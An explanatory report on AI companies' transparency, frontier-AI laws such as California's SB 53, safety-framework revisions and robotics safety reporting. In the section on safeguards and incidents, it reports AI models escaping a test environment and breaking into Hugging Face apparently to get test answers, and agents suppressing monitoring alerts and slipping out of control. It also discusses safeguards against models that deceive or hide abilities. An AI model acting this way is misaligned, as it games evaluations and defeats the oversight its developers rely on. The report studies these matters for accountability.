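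The scores by developer also show that page counts are a poor guide to which harms a company has examined. Among the 16 developers for which Reuel and colleagues print averages, Google scored highest with 1.30, followed by Meta with 1.18. OpenAI scored 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, with zeros for environmental costs and labor. These scores do not show that Anthropic's reports are worse overall, because the averages include older and shorter reports and the seven subjects exclude weapons and hacking, on which Anthropic publishes a great deal.

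### Scores for whole companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from the sources of training data to how people use the finished model. The average score was about 41.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 |
| Middle | Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 36 |
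| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 |

The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to other businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, all had middling scores. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little to gain from a high one.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but scores from different years are not directly comparable, so the rise and later fall do not reliably measure how much transparency changed. In 2024 the team began asking companies to submit their own reports, and much of that year's improvement came from information the companies first disclosed in those reports. For 2025 the team substantially revised the indicators and added several companies. Six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI, did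 not submit a report, so the team had to search for their information itself.

The new companies can't account for the whole fall, because the scores of several earlier companies dropped too. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Meta and OpenAI did submit reports, so a missing submission doesn't explain their losses, although the new indicators might. The clearest evidence of a real decline is that a company stopped publishing information it used to disclose. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, electricity and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these, even though it remained one of the three most transparent companies.

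Companies did comparatively well at reporting tests of models' abilities and risks, and worst at reporting training data, computing power and what happens after release. But many gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't rule out that a model had already seen some of the answers.

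A single score can also mislead. Mamirov and colleagues rate xAI's documentation at around 80% complete, about the same as Anthropic's, while Wan and colleagues give xAI 14 out of 100. Mamirov and colleagues had language models search for public documentation and vote on whether it covered each topic in detail. Safety tests and critical risks made up 45% of their score, and mitigations only 4%. Wan and colleagues checked the information by hand, and 34 of their 100 indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. Both scores could be roughly right, because a company can publish a decent account of its safety tests and almost nothing about how it made the model.

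### Agents built on other companies' models

Many people now use AI through agents, products that can browse the web, edit files or send messages with little supervision. An agent can cause harm directly, such as by deleting data, while a chatbot often causes harm only when someone acts on its answer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers.

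Researchers looked for public information to fill in 45 fields for each of 30 AI agents. They found none for 227 of the 1,350 fields overall (17%) and for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%). Developers were therefore fairly open about what their products do, but much less open about how they had tested or restricted them. Only four of the agents had safety evaluations specific to the agent.

Staufer and colleagues counted only information about the agent itself, not about the model it runs on. They therefore left out the safety tests that the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini publish, even though nearly all the agents depended on those models. A company that builds an agent on Claude could reasonably cite Anthropic's system card, but Anthropic tests Claude with its own tools and permissions, and a browser agent that can spend a customer's money could go wrong in ways those tests may not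 cover.

Some of the missing information may exist but be hard to find. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

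## Have laws and public pledges changed what AI companies disclose or do?

Public pledges and new laws have led more AI companies to publish safety frameworks and model reports. There is much less evidence that they have strengthened safeguards, and several companies have loosened their own rules over the same period. But California's law took effect only in January 2026, and those in New York and Illinois start in 2027.

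### Promises without penalties

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, voluntarily promised the White House that they would publish a report on every significant new model more powerful than the industry's existing frontier. The reports would cover safety tests, limitations and effects on society. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also pledged to publish safety frameworks that set risk thresholds, and to act if a model crossed one.

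The Seoul pledge led more AI developers to publish frameworks. Twenty companies signed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for advanced AI from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts twelve developers that have published a framework since the summit, whereas only a handful had one before.

Companies were less reliable about meeting deadlines and following what they had written. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, sees their record. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller framework in August, six months after its own deadline. The August version ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of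 the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Two models were also released without reports in the spring of 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. It had told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the card would come when the model was generally available. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

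OpenAI's explanation was arguably consistent with the White House pledge, which covered only models beyond the existing frontier. Google's is harder to accept because people were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro and would have been exposed to any dangerous behavior, whatever Google called the release. Each company decided what its own promise covered, and nobody had the authority to overrule it.

### What the laws require

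California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes much of this a legal duty. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. In Europe, the AI Act imposes the duties, and companies can meet them by following a voluntary code of practice.

| Rule | Starts | Who it covers | Main documents | Incident reports | Outside checks |
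|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Developers of models above a computing threshold; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Public framework and a report with each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Optional, but large developers must disclose how far they used them |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Public framework | 72 hours | Optional, with disclosure |
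| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Public framework | Required | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Enforcement since August 2026 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where needed | Deadline depends on severity | AI Office can demand documents and test models |

Penalties vary even more than the duties. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that fines under the RAISE Act can reach the same amount for a first violation. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 according to Gallagher, 3% would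 be $600 million.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies mitigations, protects its models from theft and manages risks from using them internally. The law leaves the substance of the framework, including the thresholds, to the company. But the company must comply with its framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

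SB 53 also requires developers to publish their reports before or when they deploy a new frontier model, which fixes the timing problem that Google's 2025 release exposed. Every developer's report must cover basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card counts as a report, so companies that were already publishing detailed cards had little to add.

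SB 53 covers a narrow set of harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons, certain crimes committed by an AI with no meaningful human oversight, or loss of control. It doesn't require companies to report on bias, energy use or the people who label data, which are among the subjects Reuel and colleagues found companies covering less. SB 53 therefore reinforces the emphasis on weapons, hacking and model misbehavior that the longest model reports already had. The EU code covers a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation.

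One argument for starting with such a modest law is that it can generate evidence for later policy. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this as SB 53's aim in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law. Companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them design the safety practices and gives public bodies some power to check what they claim. On this view, nobody should expect SB 53 to have made models safer within a year, but it should at least have made companies' claims easier to check. The report lists basic questions that California still has to settle, including how detailed a framework must be.

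### Models below the threshold

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Lawmakers used the amount of computing as a stand-in for a model's ability, but it has since become a somewhat less reliable indicator.

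Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic seems to be counting roughly as the statute does. A commenter there guesses that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 exceeded the threshold and that some earlier Opus models did not.

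A company that has trained even one model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer under SB 53. But most of its duties apply only to its frontier models. For a smaller model, SB 53 has these consequences:

- The company doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases the model.
- Its safety framework doesn't have to cover the model.
- California encourages it to report safety incidents involving the model, but does not require it to.

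If the company is large, it still must not make materially misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. A company has none of these duties if it has never trained a model above the threshold and isn't training one now, no matter how capable its models are.

The law adds together the computing power used in every stage of a model's training, so developers can't get below the threshold by dividing the training into stages. But the definition does not mention computing power used to generate training data with a larger model. A company could apparently train a small model from scratch on a larger model's output, count only the small model's own training, and stay below 10^26.

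Anthropic has kept publishing long system cards for its Opus models, whether they fall above or below the threshold. Some companies also publish things that SB 53 does not require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research its own models carry out, how well it oversees AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Kaplan's post, a response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI, includes the history of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training.

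This makes it hard to credit SB 53 for the publication of the reports. A company that publishes a card for a model the law does not cover must have another reason, such as habit, customer demand or an earlier pledge. The law could still matter if a company later wanted to stop publishing, but only for models above the threshold.

By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a covered model. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. They can't easily do so now, because usually only the developer knows the total computing used. The EU sets a lower computing threshold and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Pretraining loss would be hard to use in place of computing, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful for science and coding.

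### What happened to the frameworks

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to write weaker ones. To test how easily a reader could notice if a framework had been weakened, Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks with what each company had said about its revisions.

Zhu collected 43 versions from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the duty, or whether the company "must" or "may" do something. Zhu then checked whether a reader of the company's own changelog or announcement would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. Eight of the revisions came with such an account:

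| Kind of change | Material changes | Not clearly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 70% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% |
| Added | 151 | 62% |
| All | 392 | 64% |

"Not clearly identified" is the stricter of two measures. In about half of those cases, the company mentioned the general kind of commitment that changed but didn't give the details. Companies gave no indication of 118 changes, or 30%. One Google DeepMind revision, for instance, removed the example of doubling the pace of progress from its threshold for automated research, while the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels.

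Zhu's rates exclude five of Anthropic's seven revisions, for which Anthropic published marked-up comparisons showing every change. They also exclude four xAI revisions, which contained 88 material changes and which xAI gave no account of. Counting those 88 changes as unidentified would raise the rate from 64% to 71%.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. When the 173 new commitments are also counted, slightly more than half of the material changes strengthened a framework or added to it. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became stronger overall, because a company can add trivial commitments and drop important ones. A more informative finding is that companies were more likely to tell readers about changes that made them look good, though Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide the others.

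There was no clear improvement after SB 53. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three pre-2026 revisions that came with accounts of the changes, and 67% in the five later ones. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them was 78% before and 72% after. There are too few revisions for these differences to mean much. SB 53 requires only a justification, which a company can write without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of each material change and its direction. The EU code requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed, but a vague one could satisfy it.

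The study's weakest point is that language models did the initial coding and all the repeat coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. All the models were versions of Claude, whose maker wrote some of the frameworks. In a sample of fifty commitments, two models newer to the task coded 52% and 55% of changes as not clearly identified, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes. A human coder might judge some changes differently, but would have to disagree a great deal to conclude that companies clearly identify most changes.

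In February 2026, Anthropic publicly dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, one of the most important cases of a company weakening its pledges. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Kaplan said Anthropic could not bind itself while competitors raced ahead. Neither of them attributed the change to SB 53.

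SB 53 may have affected which document Anthropic made binding. Shortly before the California law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as much less detailed than the existing policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations, and argues that Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in a document that California can't enforce. If Gallagher is right, the new legal obligation gave the public little more to enforce. Zhu adds that the framework's changelog covers four versions, but that Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier ones, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

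Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reaches a similar view using expert grades. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−, and no other company scored above a D. The index reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. It also finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

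The timing suggests that the laws encouraged companies to write more. But the grades are judgments, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. The grades also depend on more than the text of a framework. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no framework but still received a D−, largely because of the rules they face in China.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as the company's first model with "High" ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. In the card's introduction, OpenAI says it is "activating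 the associated safeguards."

The Midas Project argued that some of those safeguards were missing. The group reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring protection against the model itself once the model's cybersecurity ability is rated High. This includes protection against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research and hiding what it can do. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these measures in place before the release.

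Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity ability occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. Tests and internal experts had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests.

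Several outside readers, including Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of working independently. OpenAI's position would have been much stronger if it had clarified the framework before the release, instead of explaining its interpretation in the system card for the model whose compliance depended on it.

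SB 53 does not punish a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That exception covers statements, but the duty to comply with the framework is in a different subdivision, so a court could accept that OpenAI honestly misread its own policy and still find that the company broke it. To find a violation, the court would also have to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex was above the computing threshold, which neither side addressed in its published arguments.

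No court appears to have considered any of this. California's attorney general told Nolan in February that the office could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding or penalty in the case seems to have become public since.

A related problem arose a week later, when Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. Seven days after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but lets large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide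 when a modification is substantial.

### A required template in Europe

The EU's AI Act takes a more prescriptive approach to training data. Companies that provide general-purpose models must publish a summary of the data they used, following an official template. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin looked for these summaries around August 2, 2026, the day enforcement began. It found 39 and judged that another 20 models should have had one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

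That would put compliance at about two thirds. The estimate is preliminary and depends on how the team counts models. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it might not need a second one if Sol is a version of Luna. The lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer.

The team graded 38 of the summaries, mostly giving them a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness. The template includes a question about which websites a company collected data from, but no provider named specific ones. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions they had used, so readers couldn't check whether a particular page was included. Some summaries were also hard to find.

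A template makes these gaps easier to prove. Under a general duty to describe training data, a company could argue that listing websites was too much detail, but the template requires that detail, and it is missing. The AI Office can point to the omission without expertise in machine learning. Much of SB 53 can't be checked this way, because a company that writes a vague framework may still have met all of the law's requirements. The audit covers only the start of enforcement, so it can't show whether companies will fill in the gaps once they are threatened with fines.

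### Safeguards and incidents

The best evidence that a framework has changed what a company does comes from OpenAI in August 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some internal work with it until stronger security controls were ready. A published threshold seems to have delayed work the company wanted to do, and SB 53 may have given it another reason to comply.

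But OpenAI also had a more immediate reason. In July, its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to a cybersecurity test. The company said afterward that it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. The influence of a disclosure law would be hard to separate from that of such an embarrassing accident.

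It isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI announced the break-in publicly on July 21. If it had reported the incident only to California, the report would have been exempt from public records requests, and the public would have seen at most an anonymous total in a state report in 2027. In August, the company asked California to go beyond SB 53 and require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing. It had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and one executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the extra costs would also burden smaller rivals.

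California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company on November 16. The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both grounds are much older and broader than SB 53. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, which is a more direct way to alter safeguards than requiring the company to describe them. The federal government had already used a blunter power in June, an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

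California's lawsuit against OpenAI could affect how much companies disclose. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attorney general cites OpenAI's publications against it, including its report that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers could conclude that candor is dangerous, or that withholding information is, because the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but disclosed only 27 to the public. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that, since the hack, OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports.

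## What do robotics papers report about physical safety?

Robotics papers usually report how often a robot finished its task, but much less often report how many times somebody had to stop it. The AI laws described so far do little to fill this gap. California's SB 53, for example, targets catastrophes, so it largely doesn't cover injuries such as a wrist broken by a laboratory arm. Outsiders learn about smaller accidents and near misses mostly when researchers choose to report them.

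### How teams test a robot model

Suppose a team is testing a vision-language-action model on a robot arm in a kitchen. A researcher puts a cup on the counter and types "put the cup in the sink." The model produces a short series of movements. The arm carries them out, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats until the cup is in the sink or time runs out. The researcher records a success or a failure, puts the cup back (a reset), and starts the next trial.

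In *CSO*, Xiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a method for improving robot skills. They ran 20 trials on each of five tasks, such as placing a cube in a bowl, and the robot succeeded in 61 of the 100 trials.

A success rate leaves out most of what a person standing next to the robot would want to know. A failure could mean that the gripper closed on empty air or that it swept a glass onto the floor, and a success could include a hard knock against the counter. Somebody usually stands by with an emergency stop, and the success rate doesn't show how often they used it.

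A paper that reported only success rates could make two robots look equal even if one received much more human help. For example, two hypothetical robots might each succeed in 80 of 100 trials, with people intervening in two of the first robot's trials and 30 of the second's. Since the second robot failed only 20 times, the team must have counted at least ten trials with interventions as successes. The second robot therefore succeeded without help in 50 to 70 trials, compared with 78 to 80 for the first.

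Readers would need to know why people stepped in to interpret even the intervention count. A nervous operator stops a robot earlier than a relaxed one would, and pushing a cup back into view is much less worrying than pulling a colleague's hand out of the way.

### What a survey found missing

In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, a survey published in August 2026, Domae, Shirai and colleagues looked for this kind of information in papers about moving a model from one robot to another. The same command can produce a different speed or grip on a new arm, so researchers have to collect data, align cameras and adjust the controls before the model works. The survey's authors examined how much of that work the papers report.

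Domae and colleagues searched the main papers and public supplements on nine groups of well-known methods. They could not identify counts for safety, intervention and recovery (getting the robot going again after something has gone wrong) in seven groups. They could not find enough detail about setup or calibration in three.

Seven may be too low, because the survey's table gives no number of stops or interventions for any of the nine groups. For the other two, it notes only that the models don't handle contact or recovery.

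Domae and colleagues also sorted 21 groups of methods by the main kind of work still needed to put the method on a new robot. The four categories are connecting a plan to the robot's skills, aligning the controls, managing contact, and safety and recovery. No group fell into the last category, and Domae and colleagues conclude that stopping safely and resuming after a failure have not yet become central research targets for these models.

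The empty category is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it first appears, though the conclusion may well be right. The coders gave each group only one main category, generally based on the work that had to come first. A method that still needs its controls aligned goes under control alignment, even if it might be dangerous afterward. The coders also used the safety category only for methods in which stopping, failure detection or recovery was a central unresolved problem, so a paper that didn't discuss safety at all would probably be placed in another category.

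The sorting also involved a lot of judgment. All three coders initially agreed on where the remaining work lay for only ten of the 21 groups. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.33, which researchers conventionally call fair, compared with 0.78 on what the robots shared. Most disagreements were over whether the remaining work was in control alignment or contact, so better agreement might not have put any group in the safety category.

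The missing intervention counts are more direct evidence, though they come from a small sample that Domae and colleagues chose to illustrate their argument. The sample also covers only robots that handle objects and methods for transfer between robots. It can't establish what share of all robotics papers leave out interventions. It does include some of the field's best-known models, and other teams are likely to build on these and may copy how they were reported.

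### An eleven-item report card

Domae and colleagues propose a minimum report card for such papers. They try it out on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that other researchers can download and adapt:

| Item | What authors would report | What the survey found for OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Source robot or setting | Original robots, sensors, controls and training | Training on a large pooled robot dataset |
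| Target robot | Body, sensors and surroundings | A Franka arm |
| Shared structure | Plans, representations or skills reused | The model and its coded actions |
| Modified components | Parts changed for the new robot | Either the full model or a small added set of parameters |
| Target-robot data | Demonstrations, practice trials, recovery data | 10 to 150 demonstrations for each of seven tasks |
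| Model updates | What the team retrained or left fixed | Partly visible |
| Calibration and setup | Cameras, coordinates, gripper, control rate | Part of the control rate; no calibration details |
| Real-robot operation | Practice trials, resets, robot time, reruns | Test trials; no resets or robot time |
| Safety, intervention and recovery | Stops, unsafe contact, interventions, recoveries | A few described recoveries; no counts |
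| Evaluation trials | Separate test trials, tasks and success criteria | Reported |
| Failure causes | Whether perception, data, transfer or execution failed | Not reported systematically |

The last column shows fairly clearly that OpenVLA's papers describe the model and its performance well, but the physical work around the tests poorly. An engineer repeating the work would need the missing details on resets and robot time as much as the missing safety counts. Researchers who don't think of their work as dangerous may therefore be easier to persuade to use the card.

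Only one of the card's 11 items is about safety, but several others help readers interpret it. A count of emergency stops, for example, is hard to judge without knowing how long the robot ran, because ten in an afternoon mean something different from ten in a year. The card also separates practice from evaluation. A team that reports only its final tests can leave out the period when the robot was least predictable.

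The card's main weakness is that it doesn't define its terms, so two teams could fill it in honestly and still produce numbers that aren't comparable. One team might count every press of the stop button as an intervention, while another might count only those that ended a trial. "Unsafe contact" is even harder to define, because a force that is safe on a steel pan could crack an egg or bruise a hand.

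### What authors write when somebody asks

The conference rules described so far don't call for a count of emergency stops. Xiang and colleagues reported a count anyway, and their paper includes a completed NeurIPS checklist, so readers can see which checklist questions prompted which disclosures.

The paper's answers on ethics and safeguards both fit the questions. It answers "yes" to whether the research follows the code of ethics and names four physical measures: workspace limits, torque limits, emergency stopping, and homing procedures that return the arm to a known position. It answers N/A on safeguards because it does not release a high-risk generative model or scraped data, and it points to the physical measures in an appendix.

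Xiang and colleagues report in their appendix that physical training required 127 recoveries after the robot reached a workspace boundary or made a safety stop. Training took 21.5 robot hours and about 840 attempts, so somebody had to get the robot going again roughly once every ten minutes, or once every six or seven attempts. They attribute two of the 39 failures in the 100 final trials to hardware or safety stops. Reporting only the final trials would have left out nearly all of these interruptions.

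These figures are specific, and a reviewer could check them if the team supplied the robot's logs. But they don't show how dangerous the robot was, because the total combines boundary stops with safety stops, and a boundary stop may just mean that the protection worked as intended. The appendix also omits the torque limit and whether the arm hit anything.

The count appears in an appendix on how much interaction and computing the method requires, where it helps show the human effort involved. The checklist therefore had little to do with the number being reported, though it did prompt the authors to point readers to the appendix. Other teams may well keep similar records to budget robot time, and if so, publishing them would take little extra work.

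The paper's broader impacts section is also reasonably concrete. According to that section, remaining errors in skill selection, contact and timing could damage objects, cause collisions or injure people nearby, and deployment requires testing in the intended workspace, physical limits, emergency stopping and supervision.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) discuss social impact in much more general terms in *Robot-R1*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about a robot's next movement, and they expect the method to help small laboratories and companies and to speed up the adoption of robots. They also mention the risk that robots trained this way will take unintended actions to reach their goals, which could weaken human oversight. They suggest that future work explore additional rewards to address this. Liu and colleagues also found NeurIPS papers from 2021 that left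 remedies to future work.

Kim and colleagues had less to disclose because they tested the model mainly on questions about images and on simulated tasks, where no physical arm could hit anybody. But the best version completed only about 12% of the simulated manipulation tasks, and the average success rate doesn't show what the arm did when it failed. It could have stayed still or knocked objects off the table. A simulator can record collisions without putting anyone at risk, so simulated tests would be a relatively easy place to start reporting them.

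Specialist venues don't necessarily lead to more disclosure about physical safety. Papers at the Conference on Robot Learning normally discuss limitations, and authors could report near misses there. But they can also fill that section with problems like slow grasping and small datasets, without mentioning risks to people.

Companies sometimes volunteer other evidence about safety. Google DeepMind's 2025 technical report on its Gemini Robotics models discusses safety, and the company also introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether models recognize dangerous situations and instructions. Such tests are useful because a robot is less likely to avoid a hot pan if its model doesn't recognize that the pan is hot. But a model can correctly answer that the pan is hot and still move the arm too close to it, so readers also need evidence about how the robot moves.

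### An older record from robots that work with people

Research on robots for well-being covers a longer period. These robots might lead a meditation session or keep an older person company, so contact with people is usually the purpose of the research. *Past, Present, and Future* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 216 papers from about a decade ending in October 2022.

Of the papers reviewed, 41% mentioned any ethical implications. That share falls to roughly 30% without the 36 papers whose main subject was ethics. Papers about children, older people and other vulnerable groups were not noticeably more likely to discuss ethics than the rest.

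Papers that did discuss ethics often covered privacy, trust and emotional harm, and some covered physical safety. Spitale and colleagues found little about opting out or about kill switches, which let somebody shut the robot down at once. They also found little about whether people could predict what the robot would do or see what state it was in.

In the review, 47% of the papers disclosed ethics approval from the authors' own institution. Disclosure became more common after 2017, but Spitale and colleagues saw no similar trend in discussions of ethical implications. They suggest that more institutions and funders were requiring authors to disclose approval. If so, authors disclosed it because they were asked to, much like those at NIME. The review can't establish this, because some authors surely had approval and didn't mention it.

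Most of these robots were also quite different from robots that run on today's vision-language-action models. People secretly or openly controlled the robot in 40% of the papers, and many of the robots mainly talked and gestured. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how current robotics papers address injury. They do show that papers did not usually discuss kill switches, even though the robots were regularly in contact with people.

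### What new benchmarks measure

Recent safety benchmarks allow researchers to report physical safety more precisely. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as heated cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps. It tracks force, closeness to heat, clearance from obstacles and edges, distance between a robot's two arms, and whether the robot does things in a safe order.

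For each hazard, the software calculates the remaining margin. For force, this is the allowed force minus the measured force, so if the limit is 20 newtons and the arm presses with 17, the margin is 3. A negative margin counts as a violation, and a small positive one as a warning. The benchmark adds up a penalty that grows as the robot moves further into the warning zone, and separately counts the time it spends in a warning or violation.

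Lyu and colleagues then split the usual success rate into safe and unsafe successes, and do the same for failures. For four systems, they found:

| System | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Share of successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 12.5% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 25% |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 29% |
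| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 37.5% |

The last two systems, Diffusion Policy and ACT, had similar success rates of 34% and 32%, but Diffusion Policy committed a violation in 42% of its trials and ACT in 49%. A results table that reported only success rates would not show this difference. A larger share of the weaker systems' failures involved a violation than of the stronger systems' failures, so the weaker systems were not failing safely by doing less.

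Measuring how long a robot spends in warning or violation zones can show risks that a count of violations would miss. In one trial, a robot lifted a pot successfully but spent about 62% of the time in at least one of these zones. It came too close to an obstacle or edge, and stayed near heat without crossing the limit. A human observer might have recorded one incident or none.

Lyu and colleagues deliberately filled their scenarios with hazards and chose the limits themselves, so these percentages don't predict how often a robot would hurt somebody in an ordinary kitchen. The format is more useful than the numbers, because any team that tests in simulation could report the same four outcomes for its own tasks. On real hardware, an arm with torque sensors can measure force relatively easily, but heat and clearance may need extra equipment.

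*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a robot carries out instructions that it shouldn't. It pairs scenes that require nearly the same movement but have different consequences, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. A robot that puts it on the tray but not on the stovetop has shown some judgment. If it does neither, it may only be clumsy.

For each trial, Chen and colleagues record whether the robot attempted the task, whether it reached a nearly irreversible point, and whether it finished. The second measure matters because a robot might carry the power bank to the stovetop and drop it at the last moment. A normal score would count this as a failure to complete the dangerous task, which sounds reassuring even though the robot did almost everything needed to cause the harm.

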